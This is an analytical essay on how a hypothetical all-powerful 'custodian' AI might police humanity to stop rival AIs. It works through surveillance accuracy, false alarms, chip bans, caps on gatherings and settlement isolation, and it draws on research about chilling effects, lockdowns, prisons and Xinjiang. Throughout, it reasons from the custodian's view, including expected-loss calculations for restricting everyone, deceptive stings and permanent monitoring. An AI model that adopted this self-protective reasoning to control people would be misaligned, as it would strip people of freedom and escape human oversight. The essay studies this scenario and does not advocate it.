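Training a rival AI on a small cluster could take years, so the custodian could let people study AI, own the chips and even write the program, and still have months to switch the machines off. Other dangerous acts are much faster. Someone who already has a capable model can start it within minutes, and someone with a dangerous virus can release it in seconds, so the custodian would have to prevent people from having the model or the virus at all. The faster the last step is, the more the custodian would have to rely on bans.

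Waiting also leaves people closer to success. If the custodian had scrapped the chip industry, people might need a decade or more to build a rival, even with no monitoring. With the factories, laboratories and trained researchers still in place, they might need only weeks, and a fault in the monitors or a war between ruling AIs could give them that long. Suppose the monitoring has a one-in-a-million chance each year of failing for a month, and that people then have a one-in-a-million chance of doing the custodian serious harm. The yearly risk would be one in a trillion, over 50 million times what the custodian in the earlier example could accept if it kept people for billions of years.

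A young custodian that did not completely trust its monitors would have good reason to combine them with a few easily enforced bans, such as closing the chip factories. An old custodian with less at stake could be more relaxed.

### What the monitors would miss

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose that 8,000 people in each generation try to build a rival AI and that the monitors miss only one attempt in a million. One attempt would then get through about every 125 generations, or roughly every 4,000 years. That is an extraordinary record by human standards, but a custodian that expects to last for billions of years would still miss many attempts. The danger would be lower than this rate suggests, because a missed attempt would still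 have to produce an AI capable of hurting the custodian.

Repeated checks would help if their mistakes were independent. If each check missed one dangerous plan in ten, such a plan would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of passing ten checks. But ten copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model systematically mistakes one dangerous plan in a thousand for an innocent one, ten copies will miss that plan as easily as one. The custodian could use several very different monitors, but it would then need to trust all of them.

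Plotters would struggle to find such a blind spot, because a failed test could get them arrested and would show the custodian what they were trying to do. False alarms would be a safer source of information, because whenever the custodian questioned an innocent person, that person and their friends would learn something about what attracts its attention.

Intentions are harder to detect than actions. One critic asked Goertzel how an AI Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel replied that the Nanny would be like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This is a good answer when behaviour contains the necessary clues, because a smarter observer will find more of them. But if two students learn the same mathematics, and one has privately decided to use it against the custodian in 30 years, an observer, however intelligent, may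 see no difference between them until the decision affects what that student does.

A custodian could try to expose such intentions by offering people fake chips or pretending to be a fellow conspirator. It could also monitor their brains. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, which comes from a novel by Marshall Brain, people have brain implants that let computers monitor what they see and hear and take control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. Nobody knows how well a machine could read a long-term plan from a human brain. If a machine could do this reliably, the custodian could permit almost any outward behaviour, but people would have no private thoughts.

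Slow plans are also hard to detect because every step can be innocent. One person might improve the cooling of a greenhouse, another might write a program that compresses photographs, and a third might collect old electronics as a hobby. Only somebody who connected their work would see the beginnings of a hidden data centre, and the three might not have met yet. The plan could also stretch over generations, with parents teaching children skills and never mentioning what they are for.

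A monitor assigned to one person would miss a plan like this. The custodian would have to compare people, and 8 billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so it would need a way to choose which pairs to examine, such as records of who knows whom. It would also have to keep its records for a very long time. A monitor that deleted everything at the end of each day would protect privacy much better, but it could not connect a harmless purchase today with a harmless question from 20 years ago.

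### How many innocent people would come under suspicion

When plotters are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of people who are plotters, s the chance that the detector flags a plotter, and f the chance that it flags an innocent person. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose again that 8,000 of 8 billion people are plotters, and that the detector flags 99% of them, or 7,920. The table shows the results of assessing everyone once at different assumed false-alarm rates.

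| False-alarm rate (f) | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | About 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | About 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 101 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About 1 |

If the world had only eight plotters, every ratio in the last column would be a thousand times higher. But people who want to build a rival may be much more common than would-be mass murderers, because a decent person could want to build one to set humanity free.

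People would also be assessed repeatedly. If everyone were checked once a minute, a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks would produce about 11.5 million false alarms a day worldwide, or roughly one every two years for each innocent person.

The harm done by false alarms would depend on what the custodian did next. If a false alarm led only to a closer look by a better model, most people would never hear of it. A second check with an independent one-in-a-hundred error rate would cut 8 million suspects to 80,000. A question over a loudspeaker every couple of years would be annoying but bearable. Imprisonment would be much more serious, but Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio corresponds to a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 in the table.

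A custodian that placed little value on freedom might be far less patient than a frightened public. Consider again one that would give up at most 10⁻¹¹ of everything it has for people's freedom, and that faces a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a tenth of its future if it leaves them unpoliced. Divided among 8 billion people, what it would give up comes to 1.25 × 10⁻²¹ each. If all the danger comes from the 8,000 plotters, each of them represents an expected loss of 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ignoring material costs, the custodian will leave a person free only if that person's chance of being a plotter is less than

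1.25 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. The average person's chance is one in a million, so a custodian that knew nothing about anyone would restrict everybody.

Monitoring would let the custodian free nearly everyone, but as many as 800,000 innocent people could lose their freedom. If the detector catches 99% of plotters and falsely flags one innocent person in 10,000, someone it has watched and not flagged has only about a one-in-100-million chance of being a plotter, and the custodian leaves that person free. Someone it flags has about a 1% chance of being a plotter and loses their freedom unless a further check clears them.

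### Why privacy would probably go first

The same calculation explains why a custodian would find it hard to make exceptions. Anyone it stopped watching would again pose the average risk, which is too high. It also could not grant privacy on request, because plotters would be especially likely to ask.

Losing privacy also makes the other freedoms safer to grant, which is unusual. A ban on travel does little to make speech less dangerous, but a custodian that can hear every conversation and follow every journey has less to fear from speech, meetings and travel. Suppose it values privacy and these three freedoms equally. If it can offer either privacy alone or the other three under observation, it will choose the three unless the burden of monitoring cancels the gain. People might be able to keep their privacy only by living like hermits, without the tools or companions they would need to do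 harm.

A custodian has other reasons to restrict privacy before other freedoms. Surveillance can leave science, trade and family life in place, and it can be secret. Tegmark describes a "protector god" that watches everyone closely and intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. People who did not know they were being watched would not resist the surveillance or suffer the psychological effects of feeling watched.

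Some forms of privacy could survive. Bostrom's panopticon automatically blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. A custodian could go much further and keep every recording from neighbours, employers and relatives. People might then have no privacy from the custodian but more privacy from each other than they have today.

People would be more likely to keep their privacy from the custodian if it relied on controlling chips instead of surveillance, but they would lose their powerful computers and much of their science. Alternatively, the custodian could monitor only the people it considered most dangerous, as Bostrom suggests in a footnote about giving tags to "individuals of heightened concern". That would spare most people, provided the custodian could tell who was dangerous without watching everyone first. Tens of millions of people know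 the basics of AI, and any child could learn them, so the list of people to monitor might be long and would never be complete.

A mature custodian with little to lose could stop watching altogether, but monitoring should take very few resources by then, so even a slight remaining worry would be enough to keep it going. Bans on travel or meetings would give people a daily reason to ask for change, but monitoring that nobody noticed would not. A custodian that had stopped worrying about people might therefore never switch the monitoring off.

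## What constant monitoring would do to daily life

A custodian AI could hardly keep its monitoring secret forever. Each time it stopped a plot that only the plotters had known about, everyone else would learn something about how closely it was listening. Many people would assume the worst from the start. They would be much like the people in most surveillance research, who believe that somebody may be watching but don't know when, or what the watcher objects to.

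### Reading less and saying less

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or conduct because somebody may be watching. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish leaks from Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used page views to test whether Wikipedia's readers reacted. Penney tracked 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", on a Department of Homeland Security list. The articles had 81 million views over the 32 months studied.

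Average monthly views were 19% lower after the leaks. Penney estimated an immediate drop of just under 25%, after allowing for the existing trend and excluding the article on Hamas because its readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views at the same time, so roughly 10 percentage points of the drop could be due to surveillance.

Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as *Breaking Bad*. The sensitive articles lost about a quarter of their views, while no comparison group had a statistically significant drop. But views of the security articles fell by 19% in one analysis and 7% in another, so the effect of surveillance could be anywhere from about 7 to 18 percentage points. Any effect is striking, since reading these articles was legal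 and there is no evidence that the authorities punished anyone for it.

Experiments show the cause more clearly but find smaller effects. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent news articles to 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks. Each time, participants received at random either a version that mentioned the tracking of personal data or one that didn't. One article was about new abortion bans in American states, and its surveillance version was about women who deleted period-tracking apps for fear of what the data might reveal. After reading a surveillance version, people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information about it were 13% lower, and the odds that they would answer a personal question were 23% lower.

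Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested the effect in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors the internet and imprisons critics. Before asking 5,025 people about protest, sanctions on Russia and the war in Ukraine, Karpa reminded some of them that the government could see what they did online. The reminder raised the share who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%. Most of the increase came from the question about protest. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign news but by only 0.9 points among the rest, perhaps because well-informed people know better which subjects are dangerous. Under a custodian AI, the equivalent group might be people who understand how AI works.

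These effects are small partly because the experiments changed so little. The Swiss participants already rated their sense of being under surveillance at about 3.7 out of 5, and the surveillance articles raised it by only 0.04. Both experiments measured the effect of one more reminder on people who already felt watched, and neither had a comparison group living without surveillance.

### When the watcher might be a friend

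The Stasi's unofficial collaborators in East Germany were ordinary people who informed on their colleagues, neighbours and friends. Some counties had many more of them than others, partly because the Stasi's regional offices followed different policies. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The long-term costs of government surveillance*, used these policy differences to separate the effect of informers from that of local conditions, for instance by comparing places on either side of a regional border.

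After German reunification, people in places where there had been more informers trusted each other and institutions less. They earned less, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of the study, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also found that they took part less in social activities and that more people moved away from these places. Some of the lasting difference may therefore reflect who stayed.

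A custodian would not need informers, which could spare people much of this damage. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) asked 539 students at two Chinese universities to imagine organising a petition against an unfair housing decision. Some read that the university used student informers, some that it monitored students digitally, and some that it didn't know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this.

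| Outcome | Average | Change with informers | Change with digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0 to 10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Share of students they expected to join in | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital monitoring damaged trust less than half as much as informers did, but was about as effective at convincing students that others would stay out of the protest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the text about informers stressed betrayal and personal gain. But Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey that was under way in 2015 when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin. Online surveillance and censorship then increased sharply. People interviewed just after the explosions had less confidence in free speech than people interviewed just before, but trusted each other as much.

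A custodian could lose this advantage through its own methods. If it posed as a conspirator to catch plotters, nobody could be sure that a new friend's messages came from a human. If it could imitate voices, it might pose as an old friend too. Judging people partly by who they knew would also give everyone a reason to avoid former AI engineers, even ones they liked and trusted.

### Why a machine can feel more controlling

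Xu's results suggest that people mind being watched by machines less than by humans, but research on felt autonomy, the sense of controlling one's own behaviour, often points the other way. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, and in all of them people reacted worse to a machine than to a human when the purpose of the monitoring was to judge them.

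In the simplest experiment, 107 people recalled one occasion when an AI had monitored them and another when a person had. They rated their autonomy at 2.8 out of 7 with the AI and 3.3 with the person. In another, 157 students thought up attractions for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them on Zoom and told them they weren't producing enough ideas. The AI was actually a Zoom account with that name. Students who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others, and 31% criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others. A third experiment with 117 people made the two conditions more alike, and the AI group still had fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7) and felt less autonomy (3.9 against 4.6).

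Schlund and Zitek think people expect a machine to miss the context of what they do, so they behave more stiffly to avoid being misunderstood. One student whose exams were monitored by software described trying "to become like a mannequin". Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, similarly argue that being judged out of context shapes how online workers respond to algorithms.

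The purpose of monitoring makes a large difference to how people experience it. In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the monitoring was meant to evaluate them, they rated their autonomy lower with an algorithm (2.5) than with a human (2.9). When it was meant to help them improve, the ratings for the algorithm (3.2) and the human (3.0) did not differ significantly. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that when tracking was meant to help people, they accepted it more readily if no human saw the results.

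A custodian looking for plotters is evaluating people. But people might come to believe that a superintelligent monitor understood them better than any human could, and so stop worrying about being misunderstood. None of these experiments tested a monitor that seemed to understand everything, or compared monitoring with no monitoring.

### Room for half-formed ideas, intimacy and mistakes

Privacy lets people try out ideas they aren't sure they believe. Someone working out an idea may defend an absurd version of it for an hour and then drop it. An audience can discourage this even if it never punishes anyone, because people start to think about how they sound. The theme-park experiments are the closest evidence for this. The drop in ideas did not seem to result from participants feeling less autonomy, so stress or distraction may explain it better. Inventing roller coasters is also very different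 from questioning one's religion.

Intimacy also depends on choosing who sees what. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* describes a study in which some people who knew researchers were monitoring their social media posted less, expressed fewer emotions and used more "appropriate" language. A couple who behaved like this at home would lose some intimacy even if nobody ever used their words against them. But if the custodian told nobody, two friends could still keep a secret from everyone else they knew, and sharing it would still show trust.

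The freedom to make mistakes might be the hardest to protect. People usually forget what a neighbour said at 15, but a custodian searching for slow plots would have to keep its records for decades. According to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects* (2026), Penney believes that fear of a permanent digital profile can profoundly chill how people live. A teenager who angrily threatened to destroy the custodian might wonder for life whether the remark had counted against them. The custodian could reassure people by ignoring anything they said as children, but plotters might then use children to carry messages.

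Privacy also hides cruelty. A monitor that heard everything could stop a parent from beating a child or warn a lonely person about a fraud, and some people would be much freer at home. It could do this without revealing anyone's harmless secrets, so the benefit is a reason to want a good monitor, but it doesn't make a frightening one less harmful.

### One day under clear and unclear rules

Nearly all this evidence concerns people's fear of human authorities, and most of it covers periods of only minutes or months. Life under a custodian could be worse, because nobody could vote it out or escape it by moving abroad, or better, because a machine that responded only to threats to itself would ignore most of what annoys human officials. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting which activities people would change than how much they would change them.

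We can compare a mathematics teacher's day under two custodians. She has good reason to believe that the first never punishes harmless acts. Under the second, she knows that people sometimes lose their freedom, but not exactly why.

| Part of the day | Harmless acts never punished | Unclear rules |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast with her teenage son | No change | She tells him to stop joking about the custodian |
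| A statistics lesson | She leaves out only what the law forbids | She drops every example about computers that learn |
| Lunch with a former AI engineer | No change | She finds reasons to eat alone |
| Searching for a medical symptom | She may feel embarrassed | She searches, because illness seems a safe subject |
| Buying old computer parts for a hobby | The custodian may ask what they are for | She gives up the hobby |
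| Complaining about the custodian to her sister | No change, once she has seen others do it safely | She praises it or changes the subject |
| An evening alone with her husband | Depends on how much they mind being overheard | They avoid politics even in bed |

Most of her day stays the same if the rules are clear, and the remaining changes come from embarrassment or a dislike of being overheard. When the rules are unclear, she avoids anything that resembles a forbidden act, as Wikipedia's readers avoided articles that were legal to read. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) lists uncertainty as one of four causes of chilling effects, together with surveillance, personalisation and authority, and argues that their effects add up. A custodian would already have the other three in full, so clear rules would be one of the few remaining ways to make life easier.

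Even a small risk can be enough to put people off. Someone will avoid a harmless act if

b < qH

where b is what the act is worth to them, q is how likely they think it is to get them into trouble, and H is how bad the trouble would be. Suppose that a custodian wrongly takes away the freedom of one innocent person in 10,000, and the teacher believes that her hobby would expose her to this risk. If she values her freedom at $5 million, she will give up the hobby unless it is worth more than $500 to her. If rumours convince her that the risk is one in 100, the hobby would have to be worth $50,000. The real error rate hardly matters if people don't know it, and someone who has heard of a neighbour's arrest will probably guess too high.

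Clear rules would also be hard to provide, especially in mathematics, computing and other subjects close to AI, where spelling out the forbidden ideas would spread them. The custodian could offer to tell people in advance whether an act was allowed, but asking might itself seem suspicious, and people might not believe the custodian's assurances. In Karpa's study in Kazakhstan, participants who were told that encryption kept their answers confidential were no more willing to answer than those who were told nothing about privacy. The custodian would probably have to earn trust over many years by leaving complainers alone and correcting its mistakes in public.

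The custodian would have a selfish reason to try to keep people from becoming guarded. If everyone acts guardedly, guarded behaviour no longer helps to identify plotters, and the custodian learns less from watching. But a custodian that placed no value on human science or conversation might still prefer vague rules, because they would keep people well away from anything dangerous.

### Whether an indifferent machine invades privacy

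Many people undress in front of a cat without embarrassment, and few would mind a smoke detector in the bedroom. People want privacy mainly to avoid gossip, ridicule and blackmail, all of which come from other people. By this reasoning, they lose nothing they want privacy for when the watcher is a machine that has no interest in their bodies or love affairs and never tells a human what it has seen. Xu suggests that this view might feel natural because humans evolved to guard their privacy when they sense another person nearby, and a computer gives no sign of a person.

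The usual reply is that the custodian, unlike a cat, can act on what it sees. People would talk very differently in front of a kitchen camera that can summon armed drones than in front of an identical one that turns on a light when somebody enters, even though neither camera is curious. The custodian is also not really indifferent. Even if it doesn't care that two people are having an affair, it cares a great deal whether either could help build a rival AI, and it may study the affair to find out.

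The call-centre experiment gives this reply some support. Participants imagined an algorithm analysing a sample of their calls, and they felt much less autonomy if it was judging them than if it was helping them. Even so, the reply shows only that people have something to fear from a powerful watcher. A defender of the machine could accept this and say that the teacher in the example has lost some of her freedom and security but none of her privacy.

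That defence is hard to maintain for a mind as capable as a custodian's. A camera stores images without understanding them, but a custodian could work out that a woman was pregnant before she had told her husband, or that a man no longer believed in his religion. If privacy includes deciding who knows such things, both have lost some of it, even if the custodian never acts on what it knows. People seem to feel this even about much simpler machines. Schlund and Zitek (2021), in *I'll be Watching You*, report that across four studies people felt that monitoring by an AI invaded their privacy more than monitoring by human managers did.

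How much constant monitoring would affect people probably depends on what they are doing. Many religious people have believed that a god sees everything they do, and they have still fallen in love and kept secrets from their neighbours. A custodian that reliably ignored ordinary life might interfere with such things just as little. But people would have good reason to mind being watched wherever an innocent act could look like a threat. If the custodian were quick to suspect threats, that could include much teaching, invention and friendship.

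### Whether people would get used to it

Some researchers expect chilling effects to fade as surveillance becomes familiar. Penney's figures on this are mixed. Leaving out the article on Hamas, monthly views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, then fell by about 26,000 a month over the following year. The trend does not change significantly when that article is included. In the Swiss experiment, there was little sign that the effects built up over six weeks. People who happened to read more of the surveillance articles were less comfortable overall with searching for information, but not measurably less comfortable with sharing opinions or personal details.

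It is also hard to tell whether people have stopped caring about surveillance or are so used to being cautious that they no longer notice it. A person who gave up reading about politics ten years ago might honestly say that monitoring doesn't affect them. Approval of surveillance doesn't show that people are unaffected either. Karpa reports that about 61% of people in China think the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online messages, compared with about 32% in Kazakhstan, yet self-censorship is also more common in China. Karpa suggests that people may approve of surveillance to cope with the stress it causes.

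In East Germany, the distrust that surveillance seems to have produced persisted after the Stasi had gone, even though people were then free to say what they liked. If a custodian relaxed its monitoring after a few dangerous decades, people might likewise go on behaving as if it were listening closely, especially since they couldn't check.

No society has ever had complete monitoring, so nobody has studied people who spent their whole lives under it. Such people might not find it distressing, since they would remember nothing else, and if the monitor had helped them since childhood, they might confide in it more readily than in their parents. But children today also grow up closely supervised by adults who can punish them, and many still start closing their bedroom doors in their teens. The wish for privacy may therefore develop in people who have had very little of it, although a closed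 door might satisfy it if the only other watcher was a machine they never saw.

People raised under constant monitoring could lose something even if they never missed it. People who grow up without books don't long for particular novels, but they have fewer ideas to choose from. Similarly, a society that had never had private conversation might have fewer odd theories and fewer people who had changed their minds, and nobody in it would know what was missing. If only felt satisfaction matters, this is not a harm, but by that standard a custodian could take away any other freedom without harm by raising children who did not want it.

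## What limits on meeting and moving would do to communities

Limits on meeting and moving can make it impossible to visit a friend, join a choir or marry someone from another town, all of which people can still do under constant surveillance. How much people would lose depends on the kind of limit, because a card game needs four people in one room, while a religion or a science may need thousands who never all meet.

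### Three ways to keep people apart

A custodian that wanted to prevent coordination could choose from a wide range of rules. Three examples, with invented numbers, cover most of it:

- **A cap on gatherings.** No more than ten people may meet, in person or on a live call, but anyone may travel anywhere and write to anyone.
- **Filtered communication.** People live in settlements of about 10,000 and may hold any meeting they like there. They can't leave, and the custodian decides which messages between settlements to deliver.
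- **Small-group isolation.** People live in groups of about 150 and have no contact with anyone else.

| Activity | Cap of ten | Filtered communication | Groups of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Survives, without big parties | Distant friends can only write | Only within the group |
| Marriage | Survives, with small weddings | Only within the settlement | A handful of possible partners |
| Worship | Prayer groups, but no full congregations | Full congregations, but no pilgrimages | Whatever faith the group shares |
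| Clubs | Chess, but not football | Most popular hobbies | Whatever a few neighbours enjoy |
| Unions | Small branches that agree by letter | Local unions only | Almost none |
| Politics | Small meetings and delegates | Local government | A village meeting |
| Scholarship | Mostly survives | Depends on what the custodian delivers | Mostly reading old books |
| Art | Novels and string quartets | Local theatres and orchestras | Songs, stories and crafts |

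Communities could survive a cap of ten people per gathering. A congregation of 200 could split into 20 groups that all studied the same sermon, although the whole congregation could never sing together. Politics could survive too. If every group of ten sent a delegate to a meeting of ten delegates, and those meetings sent delegates to others, ten layers would connect all 8 billion people. A custodian afraid of coordination would want to stop this, so it would probably also ban anyone from speaking for absent members. That ban would end national unions, churches and parties, which the cap alone would only inconvenience.

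The damage from filtered communication depends on what the filter blocks. If the custodian held back only plans for a rival AI, most distant friendships and most scholarship could continue by letter. A more cautious custodian might hold back anything it couldn't explain. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then a clerk in Madras, posted pages of strange formulas to the mathematician G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, who recognised their value and brought him to England. Such a custodian might have stopped that letter, and Ramanujan could not have made the journey.

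People would also not know what the custodian had held back. If a friend stopped writing, they could not tell whether the friend had died, lost interest or written something forbidden. Rare interests would be harder to pursue even if the filter let most messages through. If one person in 10,000 wants to play the lute, there are 800,000 such people in the world but only about one in each settlement of 10,000, and letters are a poor substitute for playing together.

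### What a group of 150 could not provide

A group of 150 people with ages spread evenly from 0 to 75 has about two people for each year of age. A woman looking for a husband within five years of her own age would have about 11 candidates before ruling out relatives and married men, and a gay man looking for a partner might have none.

The shortage would get worse with each generation as everyone became related. If N people in each generation have children and pair off at random, the average level of inbreeding after t generations is roughly

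F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

With 50 parents in each generation, the inbreeding coefficient F passes the level for children of first cousins (6.25%) after seven generations, or about two centuries. A custodian could prevent this with medicine or by moving a few young people between groups, though the families of those who moved might never hear from them again.

Scholarship would run short of people even sooner. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the talent and inclination to do original mathematics. At any time, about one group in seven would contain such a person, but only one in 100 would contain two. A mathematician alone in a group could still read all earlier mathematics, if the custodian allowed it, and ask an AI to explain it, but would have no human colleague to point out that an idea was wrong, or that it was better than it had seemed.

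### How people coped with pandemic lockdowns

None of this shows how unhappy people would be. The largest recent evidence on this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments across the world ordered people to stay at home. Early reviews reported anxiety and depression in roughly 30% of the public, but they relied mostly on surveys that had no earlier figures for comparison.

Prati and Mancini's *The psychological impact of COVID-19 pandemic lockdowns* (2021) combined 25 studies of 72,004 people that compared lockdown with an earlier period or with places that had no lockdown. Symptoms of poor mental health were 0.17 standard deviations higher in lockdown, so a typical person in lockdown had more symptoms than about 57% of people outside it, instead of 50%. Anxiety and depression rose slightly. Well-being, loneliness and social support did not change significantly, although only three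 studies measured loneliness. Results varied greatly between studies, and neither the length of the lockdown nor the local death rate explained the differences.

Later research has not settled the question. *The Impact of Government Lockdowns* (Okazaki, Tsujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and pooled the few that were suitable. The review found no average effect on depression and a small effect on anxiety (0.08 standard deviations) that could easily be zero. Insomnia may have worsened. The review rated the evidence as very uncertain throughout. An Australian study, *Understanding the effect of stay-at-home orders on psychological distress*, describes the effects in the wider literature as overwhelmingly negative. *The impact of COVID-19 lockdowns on mental health patient populations* (Ferwana and Varshney, 2024) found that use of mental health facilities in the United States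 rose by 18% in regions with a lockdown and fell by 1% in regions without one.

A small average effect can greatly increase the number of people who need help. If symptoms follow a bell curve and 5% of people are ill enough to need treatment, worsening everyone's symptoms by 0.17 standard deviations would raise that share to about 7%. Clinics would have 40% more patients, even though most people would hardly notice the change.

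Where people are confined, and with whom, also matters. In *Mental health among Chinese university students during COVID-19*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 188 students ten times over 28 months. Students were 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations more distressed when locked down at university than at home. That is at least twice the average effect of lockdown that Prati and Mancini found. A custodian that let people choose their companions might therefore avoid much of the unhappiness of isolation.

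### Why a permanent limit might feel different

The lockdowns in Prati and Mancini's studies had lasted between one and 60 days when researchers measured their effects, and people expected them to end. People could still phone, write to and video-call anyone in the world, so their situation was closer to a strict cap on gatherings than to isolation in small groups. The studies also covered only adults, so they don't show how children would develop if they never met anyone outside their own village.

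Public approval probably helped too. Most people supported the early lockdowns because they expected the rules to protect them and their families. Prati and Mancini suggest that the effects might have been considerably worse if people had resented the rules. A custodian's limits would protect the custodian from the people it was limiting, and people would find that much harder to approve of. The custodian might still persuade some of them that a rival AI would endanger them too.

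People might adapt even to permanent limits better than their first reaction suggested. Prati and Mancini think that sharing the experience of lockdown may have brought people closer together, and everyone under a custodian would share the same limits. They also expect longer lockdowns to have only a small, temporary effect on mental health as long as the economic and social damage is limited. Governments struggled to replace lost wages, but a custodian could easily keep everyone fed and housed.

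However, the studies measured how individuals felt, and a community can lose something without any of its members feeling worse. Suppose an orchestra of 80 people disbands because of a cap on gatherings, and its members become equally happy playing duets at home. A mood questionnaire would show no harm, but nobody in the town could play a symphony any more. The cap itself causes this loss, so it would be the same however well people adapted.

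### Prisons where food and shelter are adequate

Prisons show what can happen when confinement lasts for years and security comes first. In *The Society of Captives*, the sociologist Gresham Sykes (1958) studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey as the closest thing to a totalitarian system in American life. About 300 staff governed about 1,200 men, according to a later edition of the book. In the opening chapter, *The Prison and Its Setting*, Sykes reports no acute physical discomfort, only "a grinding dullness". Nobody had tried to climb the wall for more than a decade, but armed guards still watched it from towers, a job "organized around the theme of potential crisis".

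Concern about a crisis that hardly ever came shaped the whole day. Everyone moving around the prison had to pass through one central checkpoint, and staff constantly counted the prisoners. Men could leave their cells to eat, work, study or worship only under supervision. They lived so close together that they suffered more from constant company than from solitude. According to a University of Leicester account of the book, they had no right to own anything, even a blanket. Sykes also counts separation from family and friends among the main pains of imprisonment, even for men whose basic material needs the prison met.

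New Jersey once tried keeping each prisoner alone, but in 1839 the head of the state prison reported that this damaged the men's bodies and minds. He described a choice between the harm criminals did by associating with each other and the harm isolation did to them. A custodian deciding how small to make its settlements would face a similar choice. But New Jersey was also under pressure to save money, which favoured letting prisoners out of their cells to work, whereas a mature custodian would have no use for human labour.

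In *Asylums* (1961), Erving Goffman groups prisons with mental hospitals, army barracks, ships and monasteries as "total institutions". Elsewhere, people usually sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, so someone who quarrels with their boss can forget about it at football practice. In a total institution, all three happen in one place under one authority, usually on a fixed timetable and with the same large group.

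Life under a custodian would have a single authority, like the institutions Goffman describes, but might not share their other features. Goffman notes that farm families also live and work in one place, without anyone directing them through the day as a group. A custodian's village could be like that, with families, gardens and no timetable. But patients in the mental hospital Goffman studied had "free places", where staff exercised less authority than usual and patients could relax. If the custodian monitored everything, people would have no such places unless it deliberately left some alone.

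Human guards also soften the rules they enforce. Sykes found that force alone could not keep the prison running, so guards made friends with prisoners, traded favours and overlooked some offences. Machine guards would not need the prisoners' cooperation, and the custodian could make them all enforce the rules identically. This would make people safer from cruelty by individual guards, but it would also prevent guards from making exceptions out of kindness.

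*Depth, weight, tightness* (Crewe, 2011) describes how some prisoners in England and Wales found modern prisons gentler than older, stricter ones but harder to live in, because they could no longer tell how far they could go. More than 13,000 prisoners, over one in seven, were serving sentences with no fixed end. They found it impossible to plan, and some complained that officials kept changing the requirements for release. A custodian that promised to relax its limits once people had proved harmless could create the same anxiety for everyone. People might find a permanent limit easier to live with than one that always seemed about to end.

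These comparisons exaggerate how miserable people would be. The men in Sykes's prison had lost their wives, children and reputations, and their own society had rejected them as criminals. People under a custodian would have done nothing wrong and could live with those they loved. The prisons are more useful as evidence that rulers who fear a rare disaster will regulate small, harmless parts of life, and may keep doing so after years without trouble.

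### Checkpoints and visitors in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in western China, is a recent case of dense surveillance and movement controls imposed on ordinary communities. In the 2010s, the government began a campaign there against terrorism and "extremism" that mainly affected Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), assessed the campaign using interviews, official documents, satellite images and leaked police files.

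From 2016 or earlier, armed police in Xinjiang set up many more checkpoints on main roads and in villages. One person told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that a journey of two and a half hours now took nine. Others said they needed permission to visit even the next village. Officials confiscated many Uyghurs' passports, and police systems could flag people for communicating with someone abroad. According to the UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province*, these policies separated families and cut off contacts across borders.

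Restrictions on movement can also restrict worship. People could still worship in approved places, but official guidance listed joining religious activities in another county "without valid reason" as a sign of extremism. Satellite images from December 2017 show only remnants of the Imam Asim Shrine, a pilgrimage site near the city of Hotan, and by June 2020 those were no longer visible. OHCHR could not establish how many religious sites had been destroyed, and the government says it was rebuilding unsafe mosques.

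The state also sent officials into people's homes. By the government's count, 1.1 million officials "paired up" with 1.6 million local people, and from early 2018 the officials stayed with families for at least five days every two months. The government describes the visits as a way to build friendship between ethnic groups. People who had been visited told OHCHR that they could not refuse, and that they were not allowed to pray or speak their own language while the officials were there. Several women described sexual harassment. One mother, whose husband was in detention, said that officials watched her even while she did homework with her children.

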